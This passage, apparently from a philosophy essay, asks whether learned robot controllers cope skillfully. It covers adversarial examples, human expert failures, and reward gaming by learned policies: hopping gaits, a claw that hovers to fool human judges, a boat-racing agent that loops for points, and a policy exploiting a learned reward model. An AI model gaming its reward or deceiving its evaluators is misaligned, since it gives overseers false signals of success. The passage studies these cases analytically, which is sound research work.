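### Regularities that people do not use

Perhaps the policy responds to something real that people don't notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, defended this explanation for networks that classify images. By a feature they mean any quantity f(x) that we can compute from an input x. If the right answer y is either +1 or −1, a feature is useful when the average of y · f(x) is above zero, so that it tends to point to the right answer. It is also robust if the average of

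min over δ of y · f(x + δ)

stays above zero, where δ is any change that the adversary may make.

A feature can be useful without being robust. Suppose a robot judges whether it is leaning left or right from 100 faint signals. Each signal averages 0.1 towards the correct side, so their sum is a useful feature with an average of 10. If each signal shifts by 0.2 in a direction chosen by a separate coin toss, the shifts mostly cancel, typically changing the sum by about 2, and the robot still judges correctly. But if all 100 signals shift by 0.2 towards the wrong side, the sum drops by 20 to −10, and the robot confidently picks the wrong side.

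This would also explain why random variation during training is not enough. When the shifts are random, the sum still averages 10, so training does little to reduce the policy's reliance on it. Only training that includes coordinated shifts penalizes that reliance.

Ilyas and colleagues supported their explanation with a striking experiment:

1. They altered photographs slightly, so that a network classified a picture of a dog, say, as a cat. To a person it still looked like a dog.
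2. They labeled each altered picture with the network's wrong answer.
3. They trained a new network on these apparently mislabeled pictures.
4. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

On a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a normally trained network. People couldn't have worked out the labels from what they saw in the training pictures, so the new network must have learned from faint patterns that the alterations had added. Learning these patterns helped it recognise real cats, so they must also occur in pictures of real cats. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are "a fundamentally human phenomenon", because it is people who decide that a change is too small to matter. This resembles Dreyfus's point about different standards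 of similarity.

Others doubt that these patterns count as real features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test, that a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from the patterns alone. The philosopher Cameron Buckner asked in 2020 whether the patterns are genuine properties that people overlook or artefacts of the way networks process images. Lens flare is a comparable artefact in photography. It appears in a regular way and may even indicate where the sun was, but it isn't an object in the scene.

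There also seem to be two kinds of adversarial image. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the mislabeling experiment, and their network scored 62.0%. They then altered pictures in ways that fooled one network but not others of the same design that had started training from different random settings. A new network trained on these pictures scored only 11.3%, about as good as guessing, so the alterations contained almost nothing useful. Slight random changes to the framing, angle and color also returned about 86% of these pictures to their correct classification, compared with under 5% of ordinary adversarial pictures.

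Patterns that disrupt several robot policies look more like the useful kind, because they are clearly not quirks of one network. But shared training could produce the same effect. OpenVLA-OFT is built on OpenVLA and probably inherited some of its weaknesses. The five policies in the other comparison have more varied designs, but they all perform the same benchmark tasks, and a regularity in a benchmark's demonstrations may not hold outside the benchmark. Ilyas and colleagues' experiment could be adapted to robots by training a new policy only on misleading scenes paired with the wrong movements they produced, then testing whether it could do the task in normal scenes. None of these robot studies reports such a test.

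The retraining result only partly supports this explanation. It fits the idea that a policy relies on fragile cues until training removes that reliance. But giving up a useful cue should normally reduce performance, as it does in image classification, where training against an adversary lowered the ordinary accuracy of Crawford and colleagues' classifier from 94.1% to 87.8%. The walking robot followed its commands as well after retraining as before, which suggests that its weakness came from a gap in its training rather than from reliance on a useful pattern that people fail to notice. This is not decisive, because Ilyas and colleagues describe artificial cases in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

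### Is a worst case a fair test of skill?

A defender of learned controllers can reject adversarial testing altogether, because skill, like control on Shepherd's account, depends on success across a reasonable range of circumstances. An adversary selects circumstances only because the robot fails in them. If a robot fails in one sequence of pushes out of a billion, that failure hardly changes its success rate. People have worst cases too, such as falling for a feint, and a test that nobody could pass does not separate the skilled from the unskilled.

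A skilled coper need not adjust to everything, which is a good reply to anyone who argues that if an adversary can defeat a controller, the controller does not cope. A printed pattern that took a computer thousands of steps to find is also very unlikely to appear by chance on a tablecloth.

The reply is less convincing if it means that we can learn nothing about ordinary skill from worst cases. After training against the adversary, the robot also coped better with a wet board and a mattress, though no one had chosen either surface to exploit its weaknesses. If its fall had been an isolated failure, the training should have fixed only that failure. Unless extra practice explains the improvement, the search had found an extreme case of a weakness that also affected the robot's balance in more natural conditions.

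A defender also cannot assume that worst cases are rare just because random tests miss them. The probability of a failure depends on how the disturbances arise, and real ones are often connected. When a robot's feet slide on a slippery slope, for example, its estimate of its orientation gets worse just as its operator steers sharply to save it. Random tests that vary each of these independently will seldom produce all three together. Shi and colleagues call the risk of such failures in operation "non-negligible", but did not measure how often the failures occur. A tester could do so by recording the disturbances robots meet over many hours of real work, replaying them in simulation, and counting how many come close to the sequences that an adversary finds.

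## Is a gait that exploits its reward a failure of skill?

Reinforcement learning searches for movements that raise the reward, much as an adversary searches for disturbances that make a robot fail. This search can expose anything the designer left out of the reward. A robot trained to move forward may hop, shuffle or throw itself at the ground and still score well, even in familiar surroundings. Because it may also be very good at hopping, it is unclear whether the robot lacks skill or its designer chose the wrong standard.

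### How a hop can beat a walk

A reward function replaces a task with a number that a computer can calculate at every moment. Suppose a designer wants a simulated humanoid to walk, and for each second before it falls gives it

reward = 2v + 1,

where v is its forward speed in metres per second and the 1 is for keeping its torso upright. A trial lasts at most 20 seconds. Partway through training, the robot has tried five ways of moving.

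| Gait | Speed (m/s) | Seconds upright | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diving forward | 3.0 | 1 | 7.0 |
| Standing still | 0 | 20 | 20.0 |
| Walking clumsily | 1.0 | 16 | 48.0 |
| Shuffling without lifting the feet | 0.8 | 20 | 52.0 |
| Hopping on both feet | 1.1 | 18 | 57.6 |

The reward formula deals well with diving and standing still, which the designer probably thought of. But it has no term for the feet, so hopping scores highest, and training makes hopping more likely.

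The designer could deduct 1 point for every second of hopping. The hop then scores 39.6, and the shuffle scores highest. If the designer also adds 0.5 points for every second of stepping with one foot at a time, the clumsy walk rises to 56 and scores highest.

The hop and the shuffle beat walking for different reasons. Under the original formula, a robot that never fell would score 60 by walking and 64 by hopping at these speeds, so the formula favors the hop. The shuffle scores only 52 even though it never ends in a fall, so it beats walking only while the robot still walks badly. If training settles on the shuffle early, the robot may never practise walking enough to improve.

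Engineers patch real reward functions in much the same way. The reward in *AgentWorld* (2025) includes a term that encourages a humanoid to lift its feet instead of dragging them. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards jumps of a target height and adds a penalty to prevent small hops.

### When the reward is wrong

Some of the best-known cases come from simulated evolution, in which a computer repeatedly copies and varies the highest-scoring designs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects accounts from the researchers. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks, together with the networks that controlled them, and scored each creature by its average speed over the ground in ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movements. Instead, the creatures became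 tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to keep moving. Sims stopped this by giving each creature time to settle before he measured its speed.

Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their center of gravity reached, and some scored well by being tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. This produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, swinging the foot high into the air. By this measure, some creatures' jumps improved nearly tenfold.

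Sims's and Krcah's creatures could change their bodies, which made falling an easy solution. Similar things happen with robot arms, whose bodies are fixed. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. Rewarding it only for stacking taught it nothing, because random movements almost never stacked the bricks. The team then added smaller rewards for the earlier steps, so that the arm received 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 centimetres and 1 for stacking it.

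While they were designing these rewards, the arm sometimes flipped the brick over instead of lifting it. They had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick, and flipping it presumably raised that point. In another version, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before it earned the larger one. This is the same problem as the shuffle, since stacking would have earned more reward in the end.

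The arm could learn the intended task, since its final policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. Popov and colleagues also avoided most of this reward design by starting some practice attempts partway through a successful one. The arm then learned from a reward for stacking alone, which suggests that its earlier failures came from how it was taught.

A reward can also go wrong in ways that are hard to see. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a simulated humanoid to follow speed commands with the reward

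exp(−(c − v)² / 0.25),

where c is the commanded speed and v the actual speed. When the command is to stand still, the robot earns 1 for obeying and still earns 0.85 while drifting at 0.2 metres per second. A drift of 0.05 costs it only 0.01. If stepping slightly forward makes balancing even a little easier, drifting pays, and the robot did creep forward on every command to stand still.

Bora added a penalty of 1.5 times the speed that applied only when the robot was supposed to stand. A drift of 0.05 metres per second then lowered the reward by a further 0.075, and the measured drift fell to 0.01–0.04 metres per second. These results come from a single simulated training run, but the arithmetic applies to any reward of this form.

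### When the simulator is wrong

A robot can also score well by relying on errors in the simulated physics. Sims wanted creatures that could swim, and the ones with the best scores twitched small body parts very fast. His simulator calculated motion in steps, and the twitching made its errors add up and push the creatures forward. In another project that Lehman and colleagues describe, soft robots shrank to a few cells, which caused the simulator to use longer time steps. Their lowest cells could then sink into the ground between steps, and the simulator pushed them out hard enough to slide the robots along.

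The reward was not at fault, because a creature that really swam that fast would have been what Sims wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the earlier collection, draws the same distinction between flaws in the objective and flaws in the environment. The distinction matters in practice because a robot that falls forward to gain speed can do so on a real floor, while the twitching swimmer would go nowhere in real water.

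Engineers increasingly train policies in simulators that are themselves neural networks. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines simulators rebuilt from recordings of ANYmal, the four-legged robot that an adversary toppled in earlier tests. The 10,000 rows of recorded data included no falls. Policies trained in several of these simulators fell in at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes outside them. These policies' states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of a policy that worked. The simulators were accurate on held-out recordings, so ordinary accuracy checks did not reveal the problem.

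Compared with hopping, these failures are more direct evidence that such a policy cannot walk, because it fails by any standard to keep the robot upright. But they are failures to transfer a skill from one environment to another, like those of robot arms under changed conditions.

Dharna and colleagues describe a humanoid that slid along on its hips with its hands and torso in the air. Its designers had asked for as many different gaits as possible, measured by how long each foot touched the ground, and had removed the rule that ended a trial when the torso dropped too low. They had assumed a robot couldn't travel with its feet off the ground for almost the whole trial. Dharna and colleagues list this as exploiting the environment, but the robot produced the variety its designers had asked for, so it is hard to say that it failed at anything.

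### When the gait is merely ugly

Other gaits get the robot where it should go but look wrong. In *PhySA* (2026), the reward for a comparison policy closely resembles the invented example. It has terms for forward speed and for keeping the body at a certain height, plus a small penalty for effort. The simulated humanoid walked, but its joints accelerated about six times as sharply as those of a policy trained for smoothness. It also tended towards a low posture with locked knees, which made it better at staying upright. Its trials lasted 244 steps on average, compared with 124 for the smoother policy.

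A gait's appearance depends on the training algorithm as well as the reward. *FastTD3* (2025) reports that the same reward produced natural walking with PPO, a common training algorithm, but abrupt arm movements with the FastTD3 algorithm. If the same reward can produce either gait, an odd-looking one doesn't prove that the reward was badly chosen.

Appearance is a poor guide to a robot's skill. After Bora removed a penalty for turning the waist, Bora's humanoid walked over rough ground with its waist twisted 45 degrees, the joint's limit. It fell in 2.8% of episodes, while a corrected version fell in 5.3%. There would be good reason to forbid the twist if it wore out a motor or left the robot unable to turn further. But the fact that people don't walk that way doesn't count against the robot's skill.

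### Penalties, imitation and human judges

Penalties meant to remove an unwanted movement can also suppress a useful one. Stronger penalties gave the robot trained with FastTD3 a smoother gait, but the same penalties made the PPO-trained robot walk too slowly to be useful. A penalty also covers only what the designer has noticed, as Krcah's second scoring rule illustrates.

Motion imitation replaces some of these rules with examples. In one popular method, adversarial motion priors (AMP), a second network learns to distinguish the robot's movements from reference movements, and the robot earns reward when the network cannot tell them apart. This can improve balance as well as appearance. In *ADP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave simulated humanoids sudden pushes that changed their speed by 3 metres per second. A policy trained only on the task stayed up 5.5% of the time, and one trained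 with AMP stayed up 73.4% of the time. Their own method, which compared momentum, forces and foot contacts instead of poses, reached 91.4% without requiring natural-looking joint movements.

Imitation also has limits. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) notes that the imitation method AMP often fails on rough ground or when stepping sideways if the reference movements are limited. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) combined imitation with rewards for foot height and for avoiding stumbles. Without either of these rewards, the robot stepped faster and hit the ground with dangerous force.

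The example may also be impossible to copy. Bora designed a movement in which the humanoid stood on one leg, but its center of mass lay 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot. The robot kept both feet on the ground, and seven changes to the training did not help. It still passed the automatic test that made the task harder as the robot improved, because the test averaged errors over all joints and the whole movement. The lifting hip was 59 degrees off target, but the average error was only about 4 degrees.

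A controller can also exploit a reward based on human judgment, though people seem a better safeguard because they recognise a good grasp even if they can't define one. In a 2017 experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell, people compared pairs of video clips of a simulated claw, and the training algorithm learned a reward from their choices. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to the judges to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped the judges see depth.

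Networks that score robot videos now often replace such judges. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used one of these networks, Robometer, to train a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They tested policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each kind of training.

| Training | Opened the middle drawer (%) | Failed and opened the wrong drawer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 10.8 | 8.3 |
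| Robometer's score | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| True completion of the task | 20.0 | 10.0 |

A designer who looked only at the success rate would have seen it rise and suspected nothing. Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that keeps a policy close to its starting behavior. An outcome's new frequency is proportional to

old frequency × exp(score / β),

where a larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started. Suppose a robot opens the right drawer in 20% of attempts, the wrong one in 15%, and neither in 65%, and the judge scores these outcomes 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. With β at 0.5, the frequencies become about 41%, 25% and 33%. The wrong drawer becomes more common even though it scores less than the right one, because it scores far more than the failures that used to fill most attempts.

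They used this reasoning to predict which of three arrangements would cause trouble in a cube-stacking task. Stacks of the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in the predicted arrangement and did not increase in the other two. To fix this, they scored each attempt on images altered to put every object not named in the instruction back in its original place. On the real arm, this kept wrong-drawer failures to 10.8%.

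The arm that opens the wrong drawer has the movements needed to open a drawer but lacks a reason to open this one. That is a serious failure at the task, but it would be odd to call it clumsy. Other policies earn a judge's approval without such competence. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy that scored highly on a nut assembly task without ever completing it.

### Whose standard is it?

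A robot that hops when hopping earns the most reward has done very well by the standard it was given. Dreyfus would object that the researcher chose that standard, whereas people are guided by what satisfies them. A network trained on the researcher's reward will group situations by what raises that reward.

On Dreyfus's account, skilled performers also refine their sense of what counts as a good response as they improve. A tennis player may become dissatisfied with a stroke that still wins points. The designer of a walking reward can later decide that hopping is unacceptable, but the robot can't become dissatisfied with its own hop. Most policies don't receive the reward after training, so a hopping robot at work usually has no signal of how well it is doing.

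The American philosopher John Haugeland put the complaint more bluntly in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), writing that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". He thought that nobody could properly understand a story without caring how things turn out for people. He later argued that a chess player must be committed to the standards of chess and insist on them when something goes wrong. Applied to walking, this suggests that a robot falls short because it has no stake in whether its movement is walking, and that the hop is a symptom of this.

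The philosopher Erik Rietveld's account of norms stays closer to bodily skill. In a 2008 paper, he used "situated normativity" to mean the way a skilled person distinguishes better from worse in a particular situation without deliberating. His main example, from Wittgenstein, is an architect who looks at a door, feels that it is too low and has it raised. The architect's discontent with the door moves him to correct it, though he may have no rule about door heights. Rietveld's *The Skillful Body as a Concernful System of Possible Actions* similarly gives feeling a central role in evaluating which objects matter and keeping a person responsive to them.

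This resembles maximal grip, which involves a sense of deviation from an optimum, but it also raises a difficulty for Dreyfus. He illustrates grip with Merleau-Ponty's example of a soap bubble, which local forces make spherical without the bubble representing a sphere. But the bubble feels no dissatisfaction when it is lopsided. If movement towards an optimum were enough for coping, a policy that reliably regains its hopping rhythm would have something like grip on hopping. If coping also requires the agent to feel discontent, Dreyfus's physical models leave out what distinguishes a coper from a bubble.

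### People exploit measures too

One reply is that exploiting a standard is compatible with skill. Lehman and colleagues compare their cases to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people are under pressure to maximize it. Schools teach to the test, and lawyers look for loopholes. In the 1970s, a few long jumpers started to somersault in mid-air to gain distance. Officials banned the somersault, but nobody concluded that the jumpers lacked skill.

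People can usually distinguish a measure from its purpose. Dharna and colleagues retell the case of a program trained to maximize its score in a boat-racing game. It circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets as they reappeared, and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. People playing the game also see the score, but they understand that they are supposed to race. A player paid by the point might circle the lagoon too, but she would know that she had stopped racing. Nothing in the program's training required it to distinguish scoring points from racing.

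A second reply is that people don't create their standards from scratch either. Evolution shaped what hurts and what feels good, and teachers decide what counts as a proper backhand. If having a standard set from outside ruled out skillful coping, it would rule it out for people too.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the researcher's role is disqualifying in itself. Dreyfus could make a stronger argument about whether an outside standard gives rise to concerns of one's own. Natural selection favored ancestors who left descendants, but a hungry person wants food, and a pupil who has absorbed her teacher's standard can wince at a bad shot when the teacher is away. The robot's designer could bring the standard inside the robot by adding a network that estimates, during the task, how well things are going, and letting that estimate influence what the robot does next. The estimate would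 still inherit the designer's mistakes, as children inherit bad habits from their teachers, and a robot whose reward favored hopping would now rate its hopping a success. Haugeland's slogan raises the question of whether such an estimate could ever amount to caring, but doesn't answer it.

The argument that a robot fails to cope because nothing matters to it also applies to more than strange gaits. It applies equally to a robot that hops and to one that walks beautifully under a well-designed reward. The hop exposes a gap between what the designer wanted and what the robot was trained to do, but a better reward would hide that gap without making the robot care.

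## How do human experts fail?

Whether a robot's failures are evidence against skillful coping depends partly on how skilled people fail, since they are the standard examples of copers. If good basketball players and chess masters regularly make a certain kind of mistake, that kind of mistake must be compatible with skill. Dreyfus's account of expertise concentrates on what experts do well, while psychologists have paid more attention to experts' mistakes. They have found that human skill often depends on particular conditions and that people can act out of habit even when they know better.

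### A special spot on the basketball court

Practising a throw might teach a general rule that relates effort to distance. In 1975 the psychologist Richard Schmidt proposed a theory in which each throw improves such a rule but leaves no separate trace in memory. Alternatively, people might get better mainly at the exact throw they practise. Basketball offers a natural test, because players take thousands of free throws with their feet on the floor from a line 15 feet from the basket. They rarely shoot this way from anywhere else, since an opponent could easily block the shot.

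*Especial Skills* (Keetch, 2009) describes experiments that Keetch and her colleagues first published in 2005. Eight male players from an American college basketball team, each with more than 12 years' experience, took 50 standing shots from each of seven distances between 9 and 21 feet. The researchers fitted a line to each player's results at the other six distances and used it to predict his success at 15 feet. The average prediction was 72%, but the players scored 80.8% of the time, about as often as they did from 9 to 11 feet.

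A second experiment tested eight women from a Canadian university team, who shot from five distances in two sessions, one with the lines on the court visible and one with the lines hidden by a tarpaulin. Nine women who had only played for recreation shot with the lines visible. This time, the researchers gave partial credit for near misses and for shots that went in off the rim.

| Players | Predicted score at 15 feet (%) | Actual score (%) |
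|---|---|---|
| Skilled, lines visible | 68.4 | 74.9 |
| Skilled, lines hidden | 66.9 | 76.7 |
| Recreational, lines visible | 28.0 | 28.8 |

The skilled players kept their advantage without the painted lines, so they can't have been relying on the lines. The recreational players had no such advantage, which suggests it takes a lot of practice to develop. Consistent with this, *The Development of Generalized Motor Program in Constant and Variable Practice Conditions* reports that limited practice from one distance did not produce it.

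The special advantage is also small compared with the players' general skill. With the lines visible, the skilled players' results at other distances predicted a free-throw score about 40 points higher than the one predicted for the recreational players. Their long practice at the free-throw line added another 6.5 points.

It is less clear what the advantage depends on. Keetch found that players did worse from other angles at the same distance. They also had no advantage at 15 feet with jump shots, which they practise from all over the court. She concluded that the familiar view of the basket mattered. But in *An especial skill*, ten experts lost the advantage when they used a heavy ball, although their view had not changed. This suggests they had also learned how much force a normal ball needs.

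Seven college baseball pitchers showed a similar advantage at the regulation distance of 60.5 feet, according to *Challenges to cognitive bases for an especial motor skill*. But another eight skilled basketball players took 150 shots each from five distances and did not do unusually well at the free-throw line. All these groups were small, so it's hard to say how common the effect is.

Chess is a more dramatic example of specificity. In 1973, the American psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon briefly showed chess positions to a master, an intermediate player and a beginner, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. The master rebuilt positions from real games far better than the others, but had no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. With only one person at each level, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference. Fernand Gobet and Simon later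 combined many such experiments and found that stronger players do remember random positions slightly better.

This result concerns memory, so it does not imply that a master plays a random position no better than a beginner. Most of the master's unusual memory depends on patterns that occur in real games, but the master can still calculate moves without those patterns.

### Stepping onto a stopped escalator

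People who step onto a broken escalator often lurch forward, even though they can see it isn't moving. Reynolds and Bronstein (2003), in *The broken escalator phenomenon*, reproduced the lurch with 14 healthy adults and a motorised sled. The participants had been walking onto stationary surfaces for most of their lives, though they weren't experts in any unusual skill.

They first walked from a fixed platform onto the stationary sled ten times, at an average of 0.60 metres per second. They then walked onto it 20 times while it moved at 1.2 metres per second. Everyone grabbed the handrails on the first moving trial, but within five trials nobody needed them, and the average walking speed had risen to 0.90 metres per second.

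The experimenters then told the participants clearly that the sled would no longer move. On the next trial, they still approached it at 0.71 metres per second, and their upper bodies swayed forward by an average of 11.4 centimetres, compared with 1.8 at the start. Most were surprised and amused, and all said they had believed the warning. The sway averaged 2.3 centimetres over the remaining nine trials.

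Caution is a poor explanation of the lurch, even though it is safer to expect a moving sled and be wrong than to expect a still one and be wrong. To test this explanation, Reynolds and Bronstein measured whether opposing muscles in the lower leg were active together, which stiffens the leg when people expect to lose their balance. This stiffening increased when the participants did not know whether the sled would move, but not after the warning.

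The warning made the participants walk more slowly than they had onto the moving sled, but it did surprisingly little to steady them. In a later series, the sled moved four times and then stayed still without an announcement, and the participants swayed by an average of 8.6 centimetres. This was not significantly different from their sway after the clear warning, although they knew that a stationary trial would come at some point and were more cautious.

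Merely seeing an escalator can trigger the habit. In *Lack of motor prediction, rather than perceptual conflict, evokes an odd sensation*, participants stepped onto a stationary mock-up. When the researchers uncovered its striped treads and handrails, 86% of the participants began to move differently and feel the odd sensation, which faded over repeated trials.

Past experience had changed how the participants responded to the sled, and they responded directly, without deliberating, as Dreyfus's experts do. But their response was wrong, even though they knew enough to avoid the mistake. A response can therefore be as direct as skillful coping without being suited to the situation.

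### When a good move hides a better one

The escalator habit lasted for about one step, but chess players can stay stuck for longer, even while they are deliberately looking for a way out. In *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet gave players a position with two winning solutions and asked them to find the shortest. One was smothered mate, a five-move sequence that good players learn early. The other was less familiar but took only three moves.

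Players who missed the shorter solution then saw almost the same position, with one bishop moved so that smothered mate no longer worked. A group of weaker players saw only this second version. The table shows how many found the three-move solution. The second column gives each group's approximate rating in standard deviations above the average rated player.

| Level | Rating above average | Familiar solution available (%) | Familiar solution removed (%) |
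|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Master | 5.5 | 100 | – |
| International Master | 5 | 50 | 100 |
| Master | 4 | 18 | 100 |
| Candidate Master | 3 | 0 | 100 |
| Class A | 2 | – | 63 |
| Class B | 1 | – | 13 |
| Class C | 0 | – | 0 |

Every Candidate Master could find the short solution, but none found it while smothered mate was available. Bilalić and colleagues estimate how much this distraction lowered performance by comparing the two right-hand columns. Masters with the distraction did about as well as Class B players without it, and the other comparisons show a similar gap of about three standard deviations. In an ordinary game, a player that much weaker would have almost no chance of winning.

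The groups had between six and eleven players, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the effect surprised other strong players. Twelve who saw both solutions predicted that 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one.

All of the players said they kept looking for a shorter solution after finding the first one, and those who failed searched for about as long as those who succeeded, typically under ten seconds. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, reports an eye-tracking study of another group of Candidate Masters. While these players believed they were looking for alternatives, their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in smothered mate. The habit affected what they looked at, so thinking longer gave them little new information.

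The strongest players were the least affected, so this result does not show that expertise makes people rigid. All six Grand Masters noticed the familiar solution first and still found the better one. The same pattern appeared in four other problems, where the Grand Masters and International Masters found the best move 92% of the time, compared with 69% for Masters and 35% for Candidate Masters.

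Missing a shorter checkmate does no harm if the longer one also wins. Playing a familiar move that loses is more serious, and the evidence on how well experts avoid this is mixed. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found that all their expert players avoided the familiar move when it was a blunder. But in one of the four further problems given by Bilalić and colleagues, the familiar move led to a forced loss, and a quarter of the Grand Masters and International Masters still failed to find the best move. Strong players presumably escape a bad habit more easily when they can quickly see what is wrong with it.

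### Does attention spoil a practised movement?

Some experts fail under pressure even though the task has not changed. The psychologists Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr defined choking, in a passage that *The Movement Kinematics and Learning Strategies Associated with Adopting Different Foci* quotes, as "performing more poorly than expected, given one's level of skill". They explained it by excessive attention. *Choking under pressure* describes the idea that pressure makes performers anxious to get each movement right, so they start to control it step by step, as they did when they were beginners. This disrupts a skill that normally runs without such control.

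In 2002, Beilock, Carr and colleagues tested how attention affects performance by asking people to dribble a soccer ball through a line of cones. In one condition, participants reported which side of the foot had just touched the ball, and in another they listened for a particular word. Experienced players using their stronger foot did worse when they attended to the foot, while novices did better. With the weaker foot, even experienced players did better when they attended to it. The effect of attending to the foot therefore depended on how well they had practised the particular movement, not on their general experience of soccer.

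The review *Under pressure* reports that later research by Jackson and colleagues on soccer dribbling found a similar effect of expertise. It concludes that experts are far more likely than novices to choke on a highly practised task. This lends some support to Dreyfus's view that expert action goes best without deliberation.

Pressure may also do harm by taking attention away from the task. A golfer worrying about losing may not concentrate enough on the putt. *Facing the fear*, a review of research on pressure in music, notes that over the last decade researchers have increasingly favored this kind of explanation. The two explanations are compatible, since different performers may choke for different reasons. But if distraction causes much of the choking in real competitions, choking is weaker evidence that experts should avoid thinking about what they are doing.

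The philosopher Barbara Montero, a former ballet dancer, objects that the experiments make experts attend to the wrong things. A soccer player doesn't normally need to report which side of her foot touched the ball. Even if doing so makes her dribble worse, thinking about where the defender is or how to approach the next turn might not. Montero argues that experts often think about their actions while performing, and perform well.

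Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain also think that skill and thought work together. On their view, a mountain biker can leave the details of balance to habit while thinking about which line to take through the next bend. They doubt that short laboratory tasks resemble the situations in which athletes choke. Research on athletes who do well under pressure supports part of this view. *Performance Under Pressure in Sport*, a position statement by an Australian professional body, describes good performances under pressure as involving a strong sense of control and deliberate attention to the task.

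These objections don't refute the soccer result, but they limit what we can infer from it. Attending to a well-practised component of a movement can disrupt it, but the experiment gives no reason to think that all conscious attention has this effect.

### Reaching against an unfamiliar force

Changing the physics of a familiar action tests more directly how people adjust. Reza Shadmehr and Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi introduced a widely used version of this test in 1994. A person holds the handle of a robotic arm and reaches for a target while motors push the hand with a force that depends on how the hand moves. Often, the force acts sideways and grows with the hand's speed, so the person feels no force until they start to reach.

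*The influence of catch trials on the consolidation of motor memory* shows the usual course of adaptation. People reached in nearly straight lines until the researchers turned on a force. Their first reaches against it were badly distorted and hooked, but their paths became almost straight again after about 200 to 250 practice reaches.

One simple model explains both the improvement and what happens when the force disappears. Let F be the force at a given point in the reach and cₙ the opposing force that the person has learned to apply by reach n. If each reach corrects a fixed fraction *a* of the remaining error, then

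cₙ₊₁ = cₙ + a(F − cₙ).

Suppose F is 5 newtons to the right, the person starts with no compensation, and *a* is 0.1. The uncorrected force is 5 × 0.9ⁿ after n reaches, so it falls to about 1.7 newtons after 10 reaches and 0.2 after 30. If the experimenter then turns the force off without warning, the person still pushes left with about 4.8 newtons, so the hand veers left.

This error in the opposite direction is called an after-effect. It is good evidence that the person has learned to anticipate the force, because someone who had only learned to react faster would have nothing to react to once the force was gone. The lurch on the stationary sled is also an after-effect, although those participants knew that conditions had changed.

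The model is too simple in at least one respect. It implies that when the force disappears, the path should roughly mirror the first disturbed path. Moullet, Roby-Brami and Guigon (2022), in *What is the nature of motor adaptation to dynamic perturbations?*, found a much weaker resemblance than such models predict, or none. They suggest that people adapt partly by aiming somewhere other than the visible target.

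Adaptation of this kind is quite flexible. *Visual Feedback Is Not Necessary for the Learning of Novel Dynamics* reports that people straightened their reaches whether or not they could see their movements. Levy, Pressman and colleagues (2010), in *Adaptation to Delayed Force Perturbations in Reaching Movements*, found that people could also adapt to a force that lagged 50 milliseconds behind the movement. Crevecoeur, Mathew and Lefèvre showed in *Separability of Human Motor Memories during reaching adaptation with force cues* (2022) that people can even learn two opposite forces at once with suitable cues.

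These experiments come close to measuring maximal grip and the intentional arc, since participants registered a deviation and reduced it, and each reach changed how they made the next. But the participants did not adapt immediately, even though reaching is among the most practised human movements.

### Feints

A feint is a disturbance that an opponent designs. A rugby player with the ball leans left, the defender moves that way, and the runner goes right. In 2006, Robin Jackson and colleagues showed rugby players film of an approaching runner and asked which way he would go. Deceptive side-steps misled less skilled players more than skilled ones. Experience can therefore teach people to ignore a misleading movement or to notice what gives it away.

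Expertise does not make people immune to deception, though. Basketball players often look one way and pass the other, and in 2011 Wilfried Kunde and colleagues found that people respond more slowly to these passes than to ordinary ones. Later experiments found the same delay in experienced players, who were presumably familiar with the trick.

A sensible strategy can still leave an expert open to deception. Suppose a defender who moves on the runner's first lean always stops him if the lean is genuine and never if it is a feint, while a defender who waits to be sure arrives late and stops him only half the time. If 80% of leans are genuine, moving early succeeds 80% of the time and waiting only 50%, so the better defender sometimes falls for a feint. Moving early is worse only if the runner feints more than half the time.

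### Photographs altered to mislead

Unlike feints, which exploit cues that players know about, adversarial images exploit patterns that people would dismiss as faint noise. Researchers have asked whether such images affect human viewers at all. The participants were ordinary people, but recognising a cat or a dog is a highly practised skill.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), by Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 38 people saw altered photographs very briefly and chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". They picked the wrong label more often when the alteration was designed to favour it than when the researchers had turned the same alteration upside down.

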